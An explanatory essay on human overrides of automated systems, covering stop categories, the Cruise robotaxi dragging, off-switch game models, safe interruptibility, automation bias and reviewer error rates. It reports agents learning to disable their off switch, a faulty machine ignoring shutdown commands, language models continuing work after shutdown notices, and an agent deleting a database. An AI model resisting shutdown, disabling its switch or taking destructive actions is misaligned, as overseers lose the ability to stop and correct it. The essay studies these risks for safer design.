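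A stop message sent to an agent is only another piece of input. The software that runs the agent has to deliver the message while a task is under way, and the language model then has to act on it. Either step can fail, particularly when the agent is malfunctioning. Closing the program or revoking the agent's access to the mailbox does not require the agent to do anything. A user who can do neither from a phone has no dependable override while away from the computer.

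In April 2026, another agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Even with a perfect stop button, a person would have had to notice the command, recognise the mistake and press the button in that time. Someone watching the screen and expecting trouble might manage that, but not someone who has handed the job to an agent in order to do something else.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that a central system at the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The nine-second deletion could have finished almost four times in that period. The 35 seconds also exclude any time before the order. If a monitor took ten seconds to raise an alarm and the person on duty took a minute to decide, the total would be 105 seconds. Stopping a model's output also does not necessarily stop a command the model has already sent to another computer.

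A halt time of 35 seconds can still be good enough, depending on how quickly the job could do something irreversible. A job that trains a model can run for weeks, and even 105 seconds is quick for a harm that builds up over hours, such as a model slowly working its way around a restriction. A company that publishes its halt time should ideally also publish something about the fastest irreversible thing the job can do.

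It is often easier to extend the time available for an override than to shorten the time a person needs to carry one out. Designers cannot make a pilot think ten times faster or delay an aircraft's impact with the ground, but they can build storage so that deletions are reversible. If deleted emails stay in a bin for thirty days and the agent cannot empty it, the user has thirty days to notice a mistake. A database owner can keep backups that the agent's password cannot access. Without such safeguards, the remaining option is to require approval before the deletion, as Todoist's automation does for bulk deletions, and accept the delay.

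### Stop categories and safe states

All of these cases make stopping look like the cautious choice, and usually it is. But machines can also injure people by stopping badly, which is why engineers distinguish between kinds of stop. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately and lets them coast, or fall.
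- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, and cuts it once the machine is at rest.
- A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses whichever reduces the danger more. A heavy spinning blade with an electric brake stops sooner under category 1, because the brake needs power. A robot arm holding an engine block might drop it under category 0. A related standard, ISO 13850, adds that releasing the emergency button must not restart the machine, and that someone has to start it again deliberately.

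A stop should bring the system to a safe state, in which it does no further harm. A factory press can reach one by standing still, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The 737 MAX's cutout switches behaved rather like a category 0 stop, since they disconnected the motor and left the stabiliser where it was. On the earlier Lion Air flight the pilots could fly the aircraft with the stabiliser in that position, but the Ethiopian crew could not hold it. Disconnecting Knight's router would have ended the trading, but the firm would still have held whatever it had already bought, at prices that kept moving. An agent that is deleting files should be stopped at once, but killing one that is moving files between disks may leave a file half copied, so it may be better to let it finish that file and then withdraw its access.

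Designers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that the car enters to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the definition does not guarantee the lowest available risk. In the San Francisco crash that Koopman describes, a car injured a woman further while trying to reach this condition.

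On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing, threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, and fled. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping for good 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived.

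The car moved because its software had misread the collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, engineering consultants found that the software lost track of the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car itself. It registered a side impact, after which clearing the lane would have been reasonable. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

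Cruise employed contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona to correct its cars. The car connected to them within five seconds of the impact, but by then it could have been moving again for about three seconds. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes notes from an interview with one operator, which read "You could see and hear the bumps". Another operator saw that the car was already pulling over. The car had moved again a twentieth of a second after its first stop, too soon for any person to assess the situation. Another automatic function cut the dragging short when it detected wheel slip and slowed the car to a halt. Without it the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

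Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. The movement lasted seven seconds, so a driver might well have shortened it, but hardly any driver could have reacted before it began unless their foot was already on the brake. He also proposes that after a detected collision, the car should stay where it is until someone in the remote centre has looked. This seems to me the stronger design, because it gives the people in Arizona time to do their job without requiring them to be any quicker.

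Robotaxis that stopped and stayed put had already blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that criticism of them encouraged designs that clear the lane quickly. Pulling over is the better response in most breakdowns. After a collision, though, moving needlessly is a much worse mistake than waiting needlessly, because the car may be on top of someone, whereas a minute's wait holds up the vehicles behind it. The car should wait unless it has stopped on a railway line or next to a fire. When firefighters and police reached the scene about eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff to keep the car exactly where it was.

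Cruise could also have stopped the whole system by taking its fleet off the road. The company had a written playbook for serious incidents, but one employee told investigators that staff abandoned it that night as "too manually intensive". The first company-wide message saying the car had dragged the woman went out at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the remote operators had watched it happen. Cruise's leaders knew by that morning and had the authority to ground the cars, but they kept the fleet running. The chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

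## How a machine should respond to being overridden

MCAS applied the same rule after the Lion Air crew's twentieth correction as after their first because the rule was fixed. A system that learns from its records can change its behavior in response to an override, and so can one that plans by comparing the likely results of its options.

Suppose analysts on the driver platform keep cancelling blocks on drivers who avoided one closed bridge. Software that retrains on the logs will start giving those drivers lower fraud scores, which is welcome. But if its training rewards it for every block that stays in force, it could also learn from the same cancellations to issue doubtful blocks at 3 a.m., when no analyst is on duty to cancel them.

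### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can interfere with its own off switch. The robot can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. Its objective is to do what is best for the person, but it has only probabilities for how good or bad the action would be.

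Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person never errs, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person makes no errors, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot needs no separate rule telling it to obey, because its goal is to achieve what is good for the person, and the person's decision carries information about what that is.

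Suppose the person refuses a good action with probability *e* and allows a bad one with the same probability. Waiting then yields 0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 20, or 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off when *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that rate the robot switches itself off, which is a fairly harmless failure. A more confident robot fails worse, as the second row shows.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting is best while | Above that error rate, the robot |
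|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* is below about 43% | switches itself off |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | *e* is below about 2% | acts without asking |

When a machine is 99% sure that its action is right, acting without asking does the person little harm if that confidence is well founded, but the person needs the off switch if it is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot with no uncertainty has reason to wait only for a person who never makes mistakes.

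A constant error rate is a simplification. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) makes a similar one by using a single probability that the person acts rationally. The original paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and gives the probability that they allow an action worth *U* as 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means the person is more erratic. With β at 10, the person wrongly refuses the +10 action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the −20 action 12% of the time, and waiting yields about 3.4. The formula would overestimate the reliability of a reviewer who approves everything when tired, since that reviewer's mistakes do not become less frequent as the stakes rise.

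Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### Objections to the result

In the original paper's own example of a person the machine should not obey, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. In this model, the machine's probabilities determine which people it treats like the toddler.

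Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that an assistant can do better by acting without asking the user, even when the user's answers are rarely misleading. In one example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel whose value to the user could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5 if the user's answers are always accurate. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Users mishear questions, lie and deceive themselves, so their answers could easily be misleading more often than that.

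One could reply that the assistant is right to go ahead, since it has good grounds for confidence and would gain almost nothing by asking. Neth answers that this holds only if the assistant's starting probabilities are sensible. The off-switch game was attractive because programmers would no longer have to specify correctly what people want, but specifying the right probabilities over what people want is presumably just as hard. Neth's answer seems right, and it means there is no guarantee that the machine will wait. The weaker finding still holds that a machine with more uncertainty tolerates more human error before it stops asking.

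Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant could hear the user refuse and still book, because its prior confidence outweighs the refusal. Not every rational machine values listening, either. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes a machine that maximises expected value and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may do better by its own standard if it avoids information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real systems will only approximate it.

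A programming error can also remove a machine's incentive to accept being overridden. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine with a 10% chance of having a wrong sign in its reward function, the formula that scores outcomes. The machine does not allow for this possibility. The error leads to a loss of 50 in half of the faulty cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the most that any run can earn is 2. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that continuing is better and ignores it. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to stop on command, the person can earn 0.9 on average.

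Carey's point matters because people mostly use an off switch when something else has already gone wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning. But a machine that plans ahead may avoid situations in which such a stop would work. Carey tried offering the machine a reward for shutting down. A large reward made even a properly working machine shut down for no benefit, and a reward that exactly made up for the lost work failed if avoiding the switch brought even a slight gain.

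### When the person and the machine know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its example, an assistant has code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

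| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because agreeing would yield −1 on average, and a user on version 2.0 should agree. The average result is 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that serves a rational user perfectly will sometimes act without asking that user.

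The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has. The user can then approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can tell the person everything it has observed can leave the decision entirely to them. Partial improvements are less dependable, because giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make it best for the machine to wait for the person less often. An approval screen that shows a score and a label is an example of a limited message.

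The case for waiting also assumes that asking does not burden the person. For the 99% confident robot in the earlier table, waiting gains at most 0.2, so interrupting the person is not worthwhile if the burden is greater than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about the person's wishes another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

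Later models mostly keep these conditions but change the setting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that the robot never disables its off switch when the person is fully rational, and that uncertainty is necessary to prevent this when the person is less rational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice over many steps, and at each step the machine either acts or asks. The machine learns from its rewards when to ask, so the designers have to get those rewards right.

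In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that machines will resist shutdown unless someone prevents it. A machine's goals may include respect for human preferences, which could outweigh any benefit from staying on. In the tests of language models that Thorstad reviews, some models kept working after a shutdown notice, but clearer instructions largely stopped this. Thorstad also argues that technical remedies make systems perform worse, so designers should establish how serious the resistance is before adopting them. But a hard-coded stop reduces performance less than most remedies, which is a reason to build one while that question remains open.

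### Interruptions as training data

Even when an override works, it can distort what the machine learns. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which deals with reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They assumed that the designers had chosen the right rewards and asked how to keep human interruptions from biasing what the software learns.

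"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside below the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted it to change its priorities.

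Orseau and Armstrong define an agent as safely interruptible if it ends up learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's actions, and leave the task itself unchanged. Whether this works depends on how the learning algorithm estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ by one term:

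- Q-learning: *reward now + discount × value of the **best** next action*
- Sarsa: *reward now + discount × value of the next action **actually taken***

In a simplified version of the warehouse, going outside earns nothing by itself. On the next step, the robot earns 1 for carrying a box, or 0 if a person intervenes and makes it stand still. This reward is multiplied by 0.9 because it comes later. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, which is carrying a box, so it values going outside at 0.9 in any weather. That exceeds the 0.6 for staying indoors, so the robot goes out. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, so it averages the 0.9 from dry days and the 0 from wet days to get 0.45, and the robot stays indoors.

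Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing the term that differs. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, samples the next action from the agent's own strategy instead of using the action the person imposed. The estimate for going outside then approaches 0.9 again.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruption could prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some button presses fail at random during learning, with the chance of success rising towards certainty. An operator standing next to a real warehouse robot would be unlikely to accept a button that sometimes fails, so the early learning belongs in simulation. The guarantee also applies only after unlimited learning, so it doesn't cover a robot in its first week.

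*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested the distinction in small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa with the same kind of repair did not disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa did, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries out whole strategies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

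In another grid, a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made its later moves mostly random. This time, the two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled it avoided the bottle. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions cannot distinguish a supervisor's intervention from damage it does to itself. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can get an agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky if they decide in advance which changes it should treat as part of its world.

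### Which overrides a machine should learn from

The two lines of work seem to give opposite advice. In the off-switch game, the machine should treat being stopped as evidence that its action was bad, while a safely interruptible agent should learn nothing from it. They differ because Orseau and Armstrong assume the rewards are correct, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat them as uncertain. Stopping a robot because it is raining gives it no information about the value of carrying boxes, but stopping it from putting a heavy box on top of a fragile one gives it information about how the job should be done.

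Many robotics researchers want the machine to learn from every takeover. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several methods for this. Sirius uses the person's corrections as examples of what to do, and RLIF counts the start of a takeover as a negative reward. These methods make good use of limited human attention when people step in because the robot is doing badly. But RLIF would teach the warehouse robot to stay out of the rain, because people take over when it rains.

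A system cannot infer the reason for an override from the override alone. On the driver platform, an analyst might cancel a block because the bridge was closed, or because the appeals office is shut for a holiday and a blocked driver would have nobody to call. Only the first reason should affect future fraud scores. The platform could ask analysts to record a reason with each cancellation and retrain only on cancellations whose reason concerns the driver's conduct. This adds a few seconds to each case and depends on analysts choosing the reason honestly.

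### Handing control back

Even a machine that learns nothing from an override may perform worse just after one. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose navigation software keeps a running memory of nearby traffic. When a pilot or a safety system takes over, the software's commands have no effect, but its memory keeps updating on manoeuvres the software did not choose.

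Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice with the same starting conditions and random traffic, once with an override and once without, in batches of 500 matched pairs. The overrides lasted 10 or 20 time steps. Interrupted drones had a higher risk of collision after the software regained control. Because an override also leaves the drone in a different place, the team tested the effect of its memory separately by putting the interrupted drone's memory into a drone on the original flight path. They concluded that the altered memory prolongs the higher risk because it leads to different manoeuvres, which alter the memory further.

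To address this, the redesigned versions of the software receive a signal when an override has replaced their last command, along with the command they had proposed. Training excludes the overridden steps from feedback on the software's own choices, much as Safe-Sarsa disregards imposed actions, but still uses them to train the memory. The best version had 74% fewer collisions after an override than standard software trained with the same interruptions, and 69% fewer mission failures caused by overrides. It flew no worse when nobody intervened.

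Language-model agents face a similar problem when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents and counted how many achieved the new goal within a given number of further actions. The success rate rose quickly over about the first ten actions and then levelled off. A user whose agent is still pursuing the old goal after ten actions should probably stop it and start again.

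## Whether people catch errors and whether their overrides help

In the off-switch game, a machine that assigns a 99% probability to its action being right gains by waiting for a person only if that person errs less than about 2% of the time. People who supervise software are rarely that accurate. They let wrong decisions through and also change right ones, so a test of whether overrides help has to count both kinds of error.

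### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An operator who seldom runs the process by hand has to do so when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. An operator who has only been watching also lacks the sense of what the process is doing and where it is heading that comes from being at the controls, and has to work this out first, while the fault continues.

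Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Better attention would not solve the other problem, that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote, in a passage reproduced in the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

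Better automation makes these problems worse, because operators get less practice and have less reason to stay alert as faults become rarer. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training operators.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, where the supervisor has to act in seconds or minutes. An analyst reviewing blocked drivers with the case file open is better off, and can keep in practice by deciding some cases before seeing the fraud score. But it is still hard for the analyst to check software that makes better decisions than they do, unless they have information the software lacks.

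### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias leads people to miss problems when the machine raises no alarm (errors of omission) and to follow its recommendations despite evidence against them (errors of commission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. Unlike the gauges, which were always accurate, the aid was occasionally wrong.

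Students who had an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong. The task was artificial, and trained pilots might have done better than the students.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied the same tendency with an AI coding agent. Each of 36 participants supervised the agent through six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants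 could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and rewrite any of it.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Results varied widely by defect. Participants resolved one 8% of the time and another 75% of the time.

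Participants' success rate on silent defects rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Their confidence barely changed. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but apparently only until they had a task without problems. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it may not hold up.

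A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence of a good review. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded heart rate and eye movements, but neither reliably distinguished tasks where people caught the defect from tasks where they missed it. Time spent was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for missed ones, though people who find a bug also need time to fix it. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, most rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught.

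The 39% figure probably overstates what happens at work in one respect, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and someone whose software errs once in 200 cases has much less reason to look closely. But nobody was going to use the participants' code, and people may check more carefully when the result will affect them.

Time pressure makes checking an AI's decisions harder. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with narrower approaches, such as focusing on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark wrongly.

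Adding a person to an automated system can make its decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination brought gains when the person was better. A combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than the person alone, so a hospital might gain by giving its doctors a good diagnostic program. But the review is discouraging for plans to have people correct a system that outperforms them.

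Developers still rely heavily on people to evaluate AI agents. A survey by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% of 86 agent systems in use depended mainly on human evaluation.

### The Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, obtained the questionnaire and scoring formula. The program used 24 answers. Eight came from existing records, and an adviser entered the other 16 during an interview. The program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, added up the points and recommended a profile. People in the second profile had access to the widest range of services, while those in the third could get very little in practice.

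Advisers had the final say but rarely changed the result. They did so in just under 1% of cases in early statistics, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a later figure of below 4%.

Automation bias may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because an adviser who sees that a profile is wrong may still leave it alone to avoid an argument with the manager. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, advisers who changed the program's profile were supposed to type a justification, and the software recorded the change. Accepting the profile required no explanation. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.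 *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology affected how far advisers could supervise it.

The official rates also miss some interventions. Advisers sometimes entered answers that would produce the profile they wanted, and the program then recorded agreement. This avoided the paperwork, but it made the formula look more acceptable to staff in the ministry's records than it was. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The government decided to abandon the profiling after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use.

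### Twelve assumptions about supervisors

The EDPS briefing lists twelve assumptions that organisations make when they put a person in charge of an automated system and gives a counterexample to each.

| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
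| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | 27 radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| Human supervision means that a decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a program's estimate of whether suspects would reoffend |
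| Supervisors have the authority to decide | An advisory group on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change it |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override MCAS |
| Supervisors have suitable means to override | Polish job-centre advisers lacked time, training and guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | 220 clinicians took part in a study in which wrong advice with a simple explanation led to worse choices of antidepressant |
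| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Supervisors know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
| Supervisors are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
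| Supervisors have intentions that fit the role | Australian staff issued automated welfare debt notices under targets that rewarded volume |

The list can help explain why a particular arrangement fails, but the EDPS chose the examples because they went wrong, so they do not show how often supervision works. Some examples also fit poorly. The EDPS attributes the 737 MAX crashes partly to pilots who had come to distrust MCAS, but the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

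An experiment described by the EDPS also bears on the assumption about intentions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, gave 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending either recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, recommendations from a system without that design, or no recommendations. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Such reviewers could still make discriminatory lending decisions even with plenty of time, training and authority.

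### When review adds more errors than it removes

Three rates determine whether review makes a set of decisions more accurate. The system's error rate, *e*, is the share of its decisions that are wrong before review. (In the off-switch calculations, *e* was the person's error rate.) The catch rate, *h*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. The false-change rate, *f*, is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes.

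Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate *e* of 0.5%, so 50 are wrong and 9,950 are right. A reviewer checks them all, correcting 60% of the wrong decisions (*h*) and wrongly overriding 2% of the right ones (*f*). The reviewer fixes 30 of the 50 errors, which is far better than the participants who supervised the coding agent did, but also turns 199 correct decisions into wrong ones. With the 20 errors the reviewer missed, the total rises from 50 to 219.

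If all errors cost the same, review helps only when the errors it fixes outnumber the errors it creates:

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *f* < *h* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

With these figures the limit on *f* is 0.30%, or about one correct decision in 330, but the reviewer wrongly changes one in 50. To stay within the limit, the reviewer would have to be 199 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, but is only 30 times as likely.

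A clerk who approves everything without reading it leaves the total at 50, which is a better result than the conscientious reviewer's. The legal tests of meaningful review still rightly exclude that clerk.

The same reviewer can be very useful where the system is wrong more often. On the imaginary driver platform, 15% of the automatic blocks were wrong, which raises the limit on *f* to 10.6%. Sending the reviewer only the doubtful cases also helps. Suppose the software can pick out 500 of the 10,000 decisions, and those 500 contain 30 of the 50 errors.

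| What the reviewer checks | Wrong before | Fixed | Newly wrong | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions, 0.5% wrong | 50 | 30 | 199 | 219 |
| The 500 most doubtful decisions, 6% wrong | 30 | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| 1,000 driver blocks, 15% wrong | 150 | 90 | 17 | 77 |

With the selected 500, the 20 errors among the unreviewed decisions remain, so the total is 41. That is a modest improvement on 50, for a twentieth of the work. This improvement depends on software that can identify which of its decisions are doubtful, and systems differ in how much checking they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other.

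The calculation is simplified because *h* and *f* both change with how readily the reviewer disagrees with the system. A manager who tells staff to override more will probably raise both rates, and one who makes overriding awkward will lower both. A reviewer who learns that the software is nearly always right may stop changing correct decisions and stop catching errors. Giving reviewers more evidence about each case, or more time to examine it, is the most likely way to raise *h* without also raising *f*.

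The rates also limit how many errors the Polish advisers can have corrected. If they openly changed 1% of profiles and the formula was wrong in, say, 10% of cases, they corrected at most a tenth of its errors, even if every change was right. A more precise estimate would require knowing the right profile for each person, which is hard to establish when the law required only that help suit a person's needs.

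### The last word over Überlingen

People often argue on principle that a human should have the last word. As a claim about accuracy, this assumes that the person is more often right when a person and a machine disagree. The best-known case against that assumption is a collision in 2002.

On the night of 1 July, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that communicates with the equipment on nearby aircraft and gives the two crews opposite instructions. About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended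 and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS advises pilots but does not fly the aircraft, so the Russian crew had to choose between following it and following the controller. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (2004) found that the crew's continued descent and the controller's late reaction were immediate causes of the collision. It also criticised the rules, which were inconsistent about whether a crew should follow TCAS or the controller. The controller was in a poor position to judge because he did not know what TCAS had instructed. He was also covering two workstations alone, while maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment and his main telephone lines.

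The descent the controller ordered would have separated the two aircraft if the cargo plane had stayed level, and the TCAS manoeuvre would have done so if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different plans. When a machine coordinates several parties, an override by one of them can be more dangerous than following either plan, even if that person's judgement is reasonable. International rules now direct pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

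### Bail judges and risk scores

Bail decisions are a better test of who is usually right than a single accident, because judges make them in large numbers and courts record what released defendants go on to do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied these decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended) and recommended release or detention, and then the judge decided.

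These judges were much more willing to disagree than the Polish advisers. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Judges who release more people will usually see more misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The difference between that estimate and the misconduct under the judge's own decisions reflects how well the judge picks out risky defendants.

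Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges in this city received cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore study what happened when lenient judges released people whom strict judges would have held, and extrapolate to the defendants whom hardly any judge released.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that judges' overrides of a bail algorithm raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

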